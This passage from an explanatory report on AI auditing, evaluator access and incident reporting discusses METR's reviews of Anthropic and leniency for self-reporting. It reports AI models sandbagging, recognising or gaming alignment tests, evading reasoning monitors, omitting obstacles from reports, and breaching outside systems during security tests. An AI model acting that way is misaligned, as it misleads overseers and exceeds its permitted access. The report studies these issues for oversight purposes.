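| AAL-3 | Makes fewer assumptions still, and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | The same with more confidence, but without excluding serious deception |
| AAL-4 | Has enough access to test whether the company is misleading the auditor | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters |

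In January 2026, Brundage and co-authors described AAL-1 as the best of current practice. They recommend it as a minimum for developers of the most capable systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels, for technical and organisational reasons.

Below AAL-4, an auditor's conclusion holds only if the company has not seriously misled the auditor. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, would have passed an audit that accepted the company's description of its software.

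The proposal would also require auditors to disclose financial ties to the companies they audit and wait out a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor. A non-profit body would oversee the auditors, much as the engineering colleges checked auditors' work in Gujarat, and could withdraw their accreditation.

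Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks this emphasis on verification is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the risk, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the investigators' work, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient one. If the important evidence is public, this would partly serve the same purpose as Gujarat's repeat measurements.

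The two approaches suit different questions. An auditor can verify a claim that a monitor covers 90% of a company's agents, but whether a model is trustworthy is still a research question.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic in late 2026 show what an evaluator can conclude with different amounts of access. Anthropic had published a risk report on 14 August covering the period to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model has aims or habits its developer did not intend.

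Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without being noticed. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment were present.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the model's abilities in an earlier review, in March.

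Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

These judgements are compatible. A bank with broken cameras may still be right that no thief has the tools to empty its vault, but that reassurance lasts only until the tools improve. The October review judged the risk as of July, and by the time it came out METR had published its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Brundage and co-authors recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when one of them stops being true. In this case, the assumption to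 watch would be that the models' capabilities remain limited.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have thought too highly of the monitoring, even if every statement in that version was true. This doesn't show that Anthropic removed the examples to look better, because details of how monitoring fails could also help an attacker.

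Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its pre-publication check. This is reassuring about that review, but a veto can still distort the public record, because readers never learn about the reviews that companies block. Testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score has a similar effect.

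An evaluator can reduce such doubts by showing how its review changed. When METR (2026) reviewed another part of an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences.

That October, according to METR's updates page, a METR staff member and a Redwood Research researcher also found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents for misbehaviour.

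### What deeper access changed

In November METR published a second review of the August report, this one covering Anthropic's argument about AI that speeds up AI research. METR had much more information than it did for the first review. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other internal data, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company.

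METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk was low for the models of mid-July, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't show that access alone produced the sharper finding. Still, this kind of threshold depends on how much a company's own research has sped up, which an outsider can hardly judge without internal records.

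The accompanying research found that AI progress at Anthropic, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mainly because of help from AI models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

Readers couldn't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic had redacted it. McCandlish said it was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research. A sceptic quoted by Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much". METR's terms let it say whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what it shows.

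Giving an auditor access can help even before the auditor reads anything, because preparing the material can uncover incidents the company missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search, which relied on an AI agent partly for speed, had missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

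The original count of three was probably an honest mistake. The company rechecked the same records because it was preparing for an outside review, and its detection share rose as a result.

### Why a clean system card may prove little

A system card could read much the same whether or not the model is misaligned. A misaligned model might pass the alignment tests because it recognises them, or because training taught it what they reward. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught their models to game these tests.

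Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what follows. Call a card "clean" if it reports no serious misalignment:

odds of misalignment after the card = odds before × P(clean card | misaligned) / P(clean card | aligned)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model would get a clean card 90% of the time. If a misaligned model would get one just as often, a clean card leaves the reader's estimate at 10%, however long and detailed the card is. If a misaligned model would get one only 45% of the time, a clean card lowers the estimate to about 5%. More tests of the same kind help only if a misaligned model is more likely than an aligned one to fail them.

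Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, which would weaken the tests as evidence of alignment. The company also describes how a model might "sandbag", or underperform on purpose, to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

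OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shows how hard it is to interpret alignment test results. OpenAI reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading and concludes from the similar scores that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores would also be similar if nothing had changed, so they can't settle whether OpenAI is losing ground.

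The argument is weaker for a model that misbehaves without hiding it. OpenAI also disclosed in its card that the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, so a card can contain bad news. Cards are less reliable on misalignment that a model conceals. To find that, an auditor needs evidence the model has less chance to shape, such as training records, the model's internal states and logs of its conduct in real use.

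### Who controls an outside review

Developers hold most of that evidence, so they partly control what an outside review can find. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers feared the companies could influence supposedly independent reviews by limiting publication and access.

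On 15 October Anthropic announced broader terms for METR. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. These terms came too late for the October review. NDTV describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
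| Second | More internal information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the first. Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction, so Anthropic risks some embarrassment if it removes too much. First-tier evaluators cannot do this, so readers should treat their silence on a subject with more caution.

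The developers have serious reasons to limit access. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its computer systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Under the new terms, customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture stay off limits even to METR.

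Confidentiality is a harder problem, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. METR, for example, wanted to know how much AI speeds up a company's research, which a competitor would also like to know. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under strict non-disclosure agreements. The auditor would publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would still have to rely on the auditor's word, but someone with authority over the company would have seen the evidence.

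The third constraint is time, because a review that takes months may describe a model the company has already replaced. NDTV reports that AI companies present outside evaluation as a way to advance safely without slowing down. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends slow, deep work on things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and automated checks for things that change every week.

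None of these reasons requires a developer to choose its own reviewer or hold a veto over the findings. A company can protect a secret with a narrow redaction. Critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while METR depends on the company's cooperation. Mother Jones contrasts the arrangement with the strict independence required of bank examiners.

California's governor signed a law on AI auditing in September 2026, though Mother Jones reported two months later that access for groups like METR still depended on company policy. A legal duty to be audited will probably do little unless the law also covers who appoints and pays the auditors and who checks their work. Gujarat had required factory audits since 1996, but they were still unreliable 13 years later because the factories chose and paid the auditors and nobody checked the results.

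### Testing from outside, and protecting those who do it

An evaluator who uses only public products doesn't need an invitation from the developer. iAfrica reported that Gray Swan, a startup, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that relies on its own tests instead of the developers'.

When an outsider designs the tests, developers don't choose the scenarios or which results to publish, and every model can be given the same test. But an outside tester can't see how a company trained a model, how it uses unreleased models internally or whether its monitors work. Developers can also start optimizing for outside tests once customers rely on them.

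Independent researchers can break a developer's terms of service by testing whether a model will help with something dangerous, because they have to ask it to. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that some researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued. They proposed that developers offer two kinds of safe harbour, a rule that removes or reduces penalties for people who meet stated conditions. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith safety research from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension.

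The second kind matters because a company can stop a study without going to court, by closing the researcher's account. An automated filter may also mistake the study for an attack. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, help decide who gets research access, so that a developer could not admit only researchers who view it favorably.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and another group of colleagues, addresses what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. It recommends standard report forms, disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and a way to send reports to every company affected. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on several others, so reporting it to only one developer can leave the other models exposed.

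Safe harbours that are too broad would protect people who attack a system and later call it research. *Frontier AI Auditing* would therefore limit them to auditors and researchers who follow established good practice, and would ensure that victims still have someone to hold liable. A researcher who demonstrated a flaw with harmless questions and reported it privately could qualify, but someone who used the same flaw to copy customers' data should not, even if they reported it the next day.

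## Why does punishing bad news produce fewer reports?

An operator usually learns of an incident before outsiders do, and then has to decide whether to report it. Reporting has a certain cost, while silence costs something only if the incident comes to light. An operator that weighs nothing but costs will therefore report when:

cost of reporting ≤ chance of discovery × cost if discovered

Suppose an incident has a 20% chance of being discovered if the operator conceals it, and discovery would cost the operator $100 million. Concealment then costs $20 million on average, so the operator stays silent if reporting would cost $30 million. A regulator can reverse the choice by cutting the cost of reporting below $20 million or raising the chance of discovery above 30%. It could also raise the cost of a discovered cover-up above $150 million, provided the operator could pay that much.

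Harsher penalties for an incident don't encourage reporting if they fall equally on operators who report and those who conceal. Doubling the penalties raises the cost of reporting from $30 million to $60 million and the average cost of concealment from $20 million to $40 million, so concealing an incident saves $20 million instead of $10 million. An operator willing to lose $15 million to be honest would have reported under the old penalties but not under the new ones. A smaller share of incidents gets reported, and the public count may fall too.

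### A discount that keeps the deterrent

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that leniency for people who report themselves need not encourage offences. In its basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines some of them at random and penalises anyone it catches. People who report themselves pay a smaller but certain penalty and aren't examined. If that penalty equals what silent offenders pay on average, counting those who are never caught, offenders lose nothing by reporting, and the offence is no more attractive than it was without the leniency.

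With the same odds and a $100 million penalty, the right charge for an operator that reports is $20 million. The table shows what three operators would do if they could gain different amounts by skipping a required safeguard.

| Gain from skipping the safeguard | No discount for reporting | Reporters pay $20 million | Reporters pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Complies | Complies | Skips it and reports |
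| $15 million | Complies | Complies | Skips it and reports |
| $25 million | Skips it and stays silent | Skips it and reports | Skips it and reports |

The $20 million charge produces one report without leading any more operators to break the rule. Full immunity produces three reports, but two come from operators that would have obeyed the rule if they hadn't been offered immunity.

The authority also saves some work. If 100 of 1,000 operators break the rule and report it, the authority can examine 20% of the other 900, or 180 operators, instead of 200. It can't stop examining them, because a $20 million charge is attractive only to operators who fear discovery.

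The penalty discount for reporting should shrink as discovery becomes more likely. At a 20% chance of discovery, a reporter should get 80% off the penalty, but at an 80% chance, only 20% off. Kaplow and Shavell apply this to criminals, who should get a large reduction for confessing while the police have little evidence and a small one later. A developer that reports an incident after a journalist has called about it should get much less credit than one that reports before anyone else knows.

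An offender can also admit to something less serious than what happened, as Cruise did when it reported a crash but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Kaplow and Shavell's fuller model allows for this, and its best scheme imposes the maximum penalty for a false report. People who report nothing face the most checks, those who admit to minor harm face fewer, and those who admit to the worst harm face none. A regulator that gave the full penalty discount to anyone who filed a report would encourage operators to describe serious incidents as minor ones.

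### The decision not to look

An operator can report only what it has noticed, and penalties can discourage it from looking. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, gave this problem its name, and Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, illustrate it with a company that is liable for its employees' offences. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the government detects each offence with a probability of one in five. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the probability of detection rises to one in two, partly because investigators can obtain the company's own records. If F is the fine for each offence:

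expected fines without monitoring = 5 × 1/5 × F = F

expected fines with monitoring = 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F

Monitoring prevents two offences but raises the company's expected fines by half, not counting the cost of monitoring. Larger fines make this worse, because monitoring adds $5 million to the expected fines at $10 million an offence and $50 million at $100 million an offence.

The result depends on the numbers. If monitoring cut the offences to two and raised the chance of detection to only one in three, expected fines would fall to two thirds of F. The company might then monitor, but it would probably spend too little on monitoring, because preventing three offences would save it only a third of one fine.

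Arlen and Kraakman recommend high penalties, with a reduction for companies that monitor, investigate and report. If a company that monitored properly paid half the usual fine in the first example, its expected fines would be 0.75F, and monitoring would be worthwhile if it cost less than 0.25F. They oppose full immunity because a company that pays nothing for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent that harm or limit the activity that produces it. However, their remedy requires a court to decide what counts as proper monitoring, and a company could game that standard with a programme that looks thorough but finds little.

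Employees in the example behave better under monitoring because they fear punishment, whereas an AI developer reduces incidents mainly by fixing what its monitors find. But the developer's records can still be used against it. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on AI, notes that American courts have long admitted companies' internal safety reports as evidence of what the companies knew. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, companies that suffer cyberattacks sometimes suppress the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

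Ignorance is not a complete defence. *Operational Agency* cites cases in which courts treated sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer breaches its duty of care if it could detect harm building up among its users but doesn't. It also describes how a developer could get around this duty by building a product in which nobody can detect the harm and citing users' privacy as the reason, which a regulator would find hard to challenge. Privacy is often a good reason, so the design alone wouldn't reveal the developer's motive.

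Penalties for unreported events can also push operators to look harder for them. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models laws that require companies to report security breaches. In the model, an audit can find an unreported breach but can't tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it. The company pays the penalty either way, which gives it a reason to invest in detection but also punishes honest companies for breaches they missed. Even with optimistic assumptions about the benefits of reporting, Laube and Böhme found that regulators might struggle to set a penalty that left society better off.

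### Lawsuits, share prices and headlines

A regulator controls only part of the cost of reporting. Suppose that $12 million of the $30 million in the first example is a fine, and the rest comes from lawsuits, lost customers and press coverage. Waiving the fine cuts the cost to $18 million, which is low enough for the operator to report. If the fine is only $5 million, waiving it still leaves a cost of $25 million, and the operator stays silent.

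Data breaches offer some evidence on the size of these other costs. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosure and 3.6% in the month of a discovery. At face value, a company that cared only about its share price should disclose once the chance of discovery passes about 19% (0.7 / 3.6). But companies may have withheld the worst attacks, which would have cost more than 0.7% to disclose, so the real threshold is probably higher.

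Few companies seem to have found it worthwhile to disclose data breaches. *The legal position and societal effects of security breach notification laws* reports that fewer than 0.05% of American companies notified anyone of a breach over eight years, while 88% of companies in a British survey had suffered data theft in 2009 alone. The two figures cover different countries and kinds of event, and the American data were incomplete, so the gap doesn't show how many breaches companies concealed. Still, the study identifies damage to reputation as a major reason companies break notification laws, and finds that sanctions improve compliance when authorities enforce them.

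League tables also discourage reporting when they rank developers by the number of incidents they have disclosed. Companies may also under-report to avoid exposing intellectual property, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, warns. Confidential reports would reduce both problems, but they would also keep the information from customers.

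### Employees weigh different costs

The first person to notice an incident is usually an employee, who may lose their job over a report that would save the company money. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation, and that fear of retaliation discouraged them in more than 40% of cases. The sample includes only people who reported anyway, so it probably understates how much fear discourages reporting.

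Managers can have their own reasons to keep quiet. Arlen and Kraakman point out that managers of large public companies bear much of the burden of monitoring but don't directly pay the company's fines, and may have retired or changed jobs before the company is penalised. A safe harbour that protects only the company may therefore have little effect on its managers' decisions.

Protecting employees also gives the company more reason to report an incident itself, because any employee who knows about it could tell the regulator. If 12 people know and each has an independent 3% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is about 31% (1 − 0.97¹²). That risk alone would be enough reason for the operator in the first example to report.

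The whistleblower study goes further and recommends paying informants a share of any penalty, perhaps the 10% to 30% that American financial regulators pay. Arlen and Kraakman warn against paying companies to report their own staff, since a company could encourage an offence, profit from it and then collect the reward. They prefer a scheme in which reporting reduces what the company owes but never earns it a profit.

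### Where the model is too simple

The condition for reporting assumes that an operator knows how likely an incident is to be discovered. AI developers often don't know how much their records contain. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which studies misbehaviour by AI agents, notes that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two incidents it reported. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, at first found only a quarter of the secrets it later recovered by replicating an attacker's decoding method. A developer that can't find all the traces of an incident can hardly estimate how likely someone else is to find them.

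People also tend to underestimate their chances of being caught. *How to Punish a Corporation* cites research, mostly on street crime, in which would-be offenders greatly underestimated this risk. If the operator in the example believed the chance was 10%, it would report only if reporting cost no more than $10 million. A regulator might therefore get more reports by publicising the cover-ups it discovers than by raising the penalty for them.

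American action against secret foreign bank accounts shows how people respond when they can see that the odds of being caught have changed. The government forced foreign banks and tax havens to share information and, according to NBER's *Efforts to Curb Tax Avoidance Offshore Paid Off, to a Degree*, temporarily let account holders come forward without criminal penalties. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2020) estimates that enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth about $100 billion. Most of them did so outside the leniency programmes, by starting to report correctly without admitting that they had broken the law before. The simple model leaves out this option. An AI developer could do the same by announcing a new category of incident without mentioning that it had seen such incidents for years.

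Honest reporting can also benefit a developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from case studies of other industries that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers. If a reputation for honesty were worth $12 million to the operator in the example, the net cost of reporting would fall to $18 million, so the operator would report. But the operator gains this only if customers and courts can recognise honesty, and they can't do that from a count of incidents.

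Some people report problems because they think it is right. Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for our Souls*, draw on psychology to argue that people care about others, and that the law deters partly by expressing society's condemnation. This helps explain why some engineers report problems even when doing so harms them. It also suggests that a reduced penalty, even a correctly calculated one, could weaken deterrence if it made an offence look like a routine business expense.

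Operators and regulators also deal with each other repeatedly. A developer caught hiding one incident may face closer inspection for years, so the penalty for concealment goes well beyond the fine. If a regulator promises leniency and then punishes the first honest report severely, other operators will learn to disregard the promise.

These pressures are strongest when reporters benefit from what others report. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), reporting is therefore likely to work better for risks that companies share an interest in reducing, or when the law adds safe harbours or other incentives. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) observe that few systems succeed both at learning from incidents and at holding companies accountable, because the prospect of a fine deters voluntary reports. They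 suggest governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

### Is leniency fair?

The main objection to leniency is that it lets an operator that has hurt people pay less than it deserves, and lets repeat offenders be forgiven each time they report. A common answer is to reduce the fine but still let victims claim compensation. Suppose the victims of an incident are owed $25 million. They receive the full amount if the operator reports the incident, but an average of $5 million if the operator stays silent and they can't claim until it is discovered.

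But protecting victims' compensation makes operators less willing to report. In the original example, concealment costs $20 million on average, so an operator that must pay victims $25 million after reporting will stay silent even if the regulator waives the whole fine. To prevent this, the regulator would have to raise the chance of discovery to at least 25%, or the total cost of a discovered cover-up to at least $125 million. A government that wants both reports and full compensation therefore needs inspectors as well as a safe harbour.

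Repeat offenders are easier to deal with. If a regulator watches them closely enough to raise their chance of discovery to 50%, they would pay $50 million when they report under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, instead of $20 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* models its safe harbour on schemes that require prompt disclosure and correction, and that exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases. However, an operator that knows its case is excluded has no reason to come forward.

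Evidence is mixed on how much leniency weakens deterrence. *Fool Me Twice?* (2019) found that laws which made data breaches more costly reduced companies' later breaches by up to 50%. But its data can include only breaches that somebody disclosed or discovered, so part of the drop could be due to companies hiding breaches better. *How to Punish a Corporation* describes Sally Simpson and colleagues' review of 116 studies of corporate offending, which found no consistent deterrent effect from punitive sanctions. If severe penalties deter little, reducing them for those who report incidents would not weaken deterrence much.

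A reduced penalty for self-reporting will not satisfy a victim who sees the operator pay a fifth of the usual amount. The discount is justified because it brings out other incidents that would have stayed hidden, so the case for it is weak where discovery was likely anyway. An operator should get little credit for reporting a robotaxi crash on a public street, but a large discount is much easier to defend when an AI agent breaks its limits inside a developer's own network.

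## What happened when other industries protected people who report?

Aviation, environmental regulation and medicine have all tried reducing the penalties for admitting a mistake, which provides some evidence on whether leniency works as the theory predicts. Protection was generally associated with more reports. The evidence that it made anyone safer is much weaker, because most studies had no comparison group or did not measure harm. In 2007, one such programme helped an American airline keep flying planes that had missed compulsory inspections for cracks.

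### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

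The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened in April 1976, and asked the space agency NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as saying it chose NASA because its own power to penalise people would have discouraged them from trusting the system.

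Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, controllers, mechanics or anyone else can send NASA a form describing what went wrong. NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It refers crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. NASA does not remove the reporter's name from the reports it refers.

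For all other reports, NASA stamps the strip of the form that identifies the reporter and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts can use the strip to contact the reporter before returning it. They then delete anything else that might identify the people involved, and pass urgent warnings to the FAA and others who can act on them. The most useful reports go into a public database, which holds fewer than 20% of those submitted, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

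Reporters get two separate protections. The first is a use limit, a rule that a report may not be used for certain purposes: the FAA may not use an ASRS report as evidence in enforcement unless it concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn of the same event from radar or a witness. The second protection then applies. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets these conditions:

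- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip proves that the last condition was met. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes using the system. Accascina briefly entered restricted airspace without permission after another radio call blocked the part of a controller's message that would have distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". Nobody was hurt, but another pilot could make the same mistake on a busier day.

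The waiver may not cover a mistake even if it wasn't deliberate. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, agreed that a pilot had not acted deliberately but still held that the conduct was not "inadvertent". A pilot deciding whether to report therefore can't be sure that a mistake will count as inadvertent. The use limit is more dependable because it applies regardless of the pilot's state of mind.

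NASA's independence matters as much as the waiver. Wei and Heim note that an agency with no power to punish can more easily win the trust of people who report, and that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make the regulators look bad. NASA also bars the system's analysts and managers from holding jobs with the FAA or the airlines.

### What the volume of reports can show

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million since 1976. It received 8,846 in February 2026, including 4,695 from airline and air taxi pilots and 260 from mechanics. The monthly average in 2023 was 8,841, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

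Like any count of incidents, these numbers can't show whether flying has become safer. NASA credits the reports with helping shape several safety measures, including a 1981 rule against cockpit distractions during critical parts of a flight, but it concedes that no one can know how many accidents were prevented.

Even people who run reporting schemes interpret changes in the number of reports differently. Reports from crews in the US Air Force's transport and tanker fleet fell about 21%, from 688 in fiscal year 2024 to a projected 543 in 2025. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) treats the drop as a cause for concern.

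The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a similar scheme for charter companies, was more optimistic about the decline in its own reports. Its members' reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and the foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested seasonal effects, better safety or less willingness to report as possible causes. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the lower volume an encouraging sign of safety but promised to watch for "reporting fatigue". The foundation's figures imply an average of about 168 reports a month in the second half of the year, more than in June, so part of the spring decline was probably seasonal.

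### Where just culture draws the line

ASRS protects people who report inadvertent violations, but not deliberate ones. Aviation applies this kind of distinction more broadly under the name "just culture", which lets people admit honest mistakes without punishment, but not recklessness or deliberate harm. Just culture replaced the "no-blame culture" of the 1990s. In a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), the psychologist James Reason wrote that the older approach failed to confront people who knowingly and repeatedly did dangerous things. He added that organisations trying the new approach were judging only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. That figure is a general impression, not a study result, but if it is roughly right, most people have little to fear from an honest report.

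The network's guide separates four kinds of conduct. The examples here are invented.

| Conduct | Example from air traffic control | Usual treatment under just culture |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Reading out the wrong altitude | No punishment |
| Negligence | Missing a conflict that a careful colleague would have seen | Disputed, but usually retraining instead of punishment |
| Recklessness | Leaving a busy radar screen unattended despite knowing the danger | Punishment |
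| Wilful violation | Sending an aircraft into closed airspace on purpose | Punishment |

One way to apply the distinction is the "substitution test", in which investigators ask whether a colleague with similar training and experience would probably have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual achieves little, because the next person in the job is likely to repeat the mistake. The test can also reveal that a whole team has been breaking an unworkable rule, in which case the fault may lie with the managers who wrote it. The severity of the outcome is a poor guide to blame because it depends partly on luck. Two air traffic controllers can make the same slip when only one of them has two aircraft close together.

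Deciding whether to punish negligence is difficult. The guide quotes the American Law Institute's argument that fear of punishment gives people an additional reason to take care. The opposing view is that a threat can't deter people who don't realise they are taking a risk. New Zealand's regulator took the second view and promised to act only against recklessness, but the country's aviation law still made carelessness an offence. The regulator believed that this was why many people in the industry hesitated to report despite its promise.

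### Just culture in European law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, requires aviation workers to report certain safety events and allows them to report others. Authorities and companies may use the information only to maintain or improve safety, not to assign blame or liability.

The regulation protects reporters in three ways. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report. In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use a report against its author or other people it mentions. Governments must not start proceedings over unintentional violations they know about only from a report. This last protection is subject to national criminal law, so a prosecutor in a country with a strict criminal code may still be able to bring a case.

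The protection has two exceptions. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Ordinary negligence falls well short of this. Each company must write its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and each country must name a body that workers can complain to if an employer breaks them.

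The regulation's preamble also states that authorities should not use the exchanged reports to set benchmarks for safety performance. Such benchmarks would discourage reporting, as league tables do.

The European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020) reviewed the regulation's first years. Europe's central database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019. Accidents fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. The Commission concluded only that the regulation had probably contributed to this fall, because other safety measures were changing too and nobody could be certain what would have happened without it.

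The rise in reports is also hard to attribute to protection, because the regulation extended reporting duties to companies the previous law had not covered, and traffic was growing. Eleven countries had failed to appoint the body meant to enforce the protections, so many workers lacked a safeguard the law promised. In small companies, colleagues could often guess from the circumstances described in an anonymised report who had filed it.

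A few years after fatal accidents in Milan in 2001 and over Überlingen in 2002, FlightGlobal reported on an independent study of European air traffic control. The study found that safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, blamed the poor reporting on most countries' lack of just culture protection for people who report.

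### Danish controllers before and after 2001

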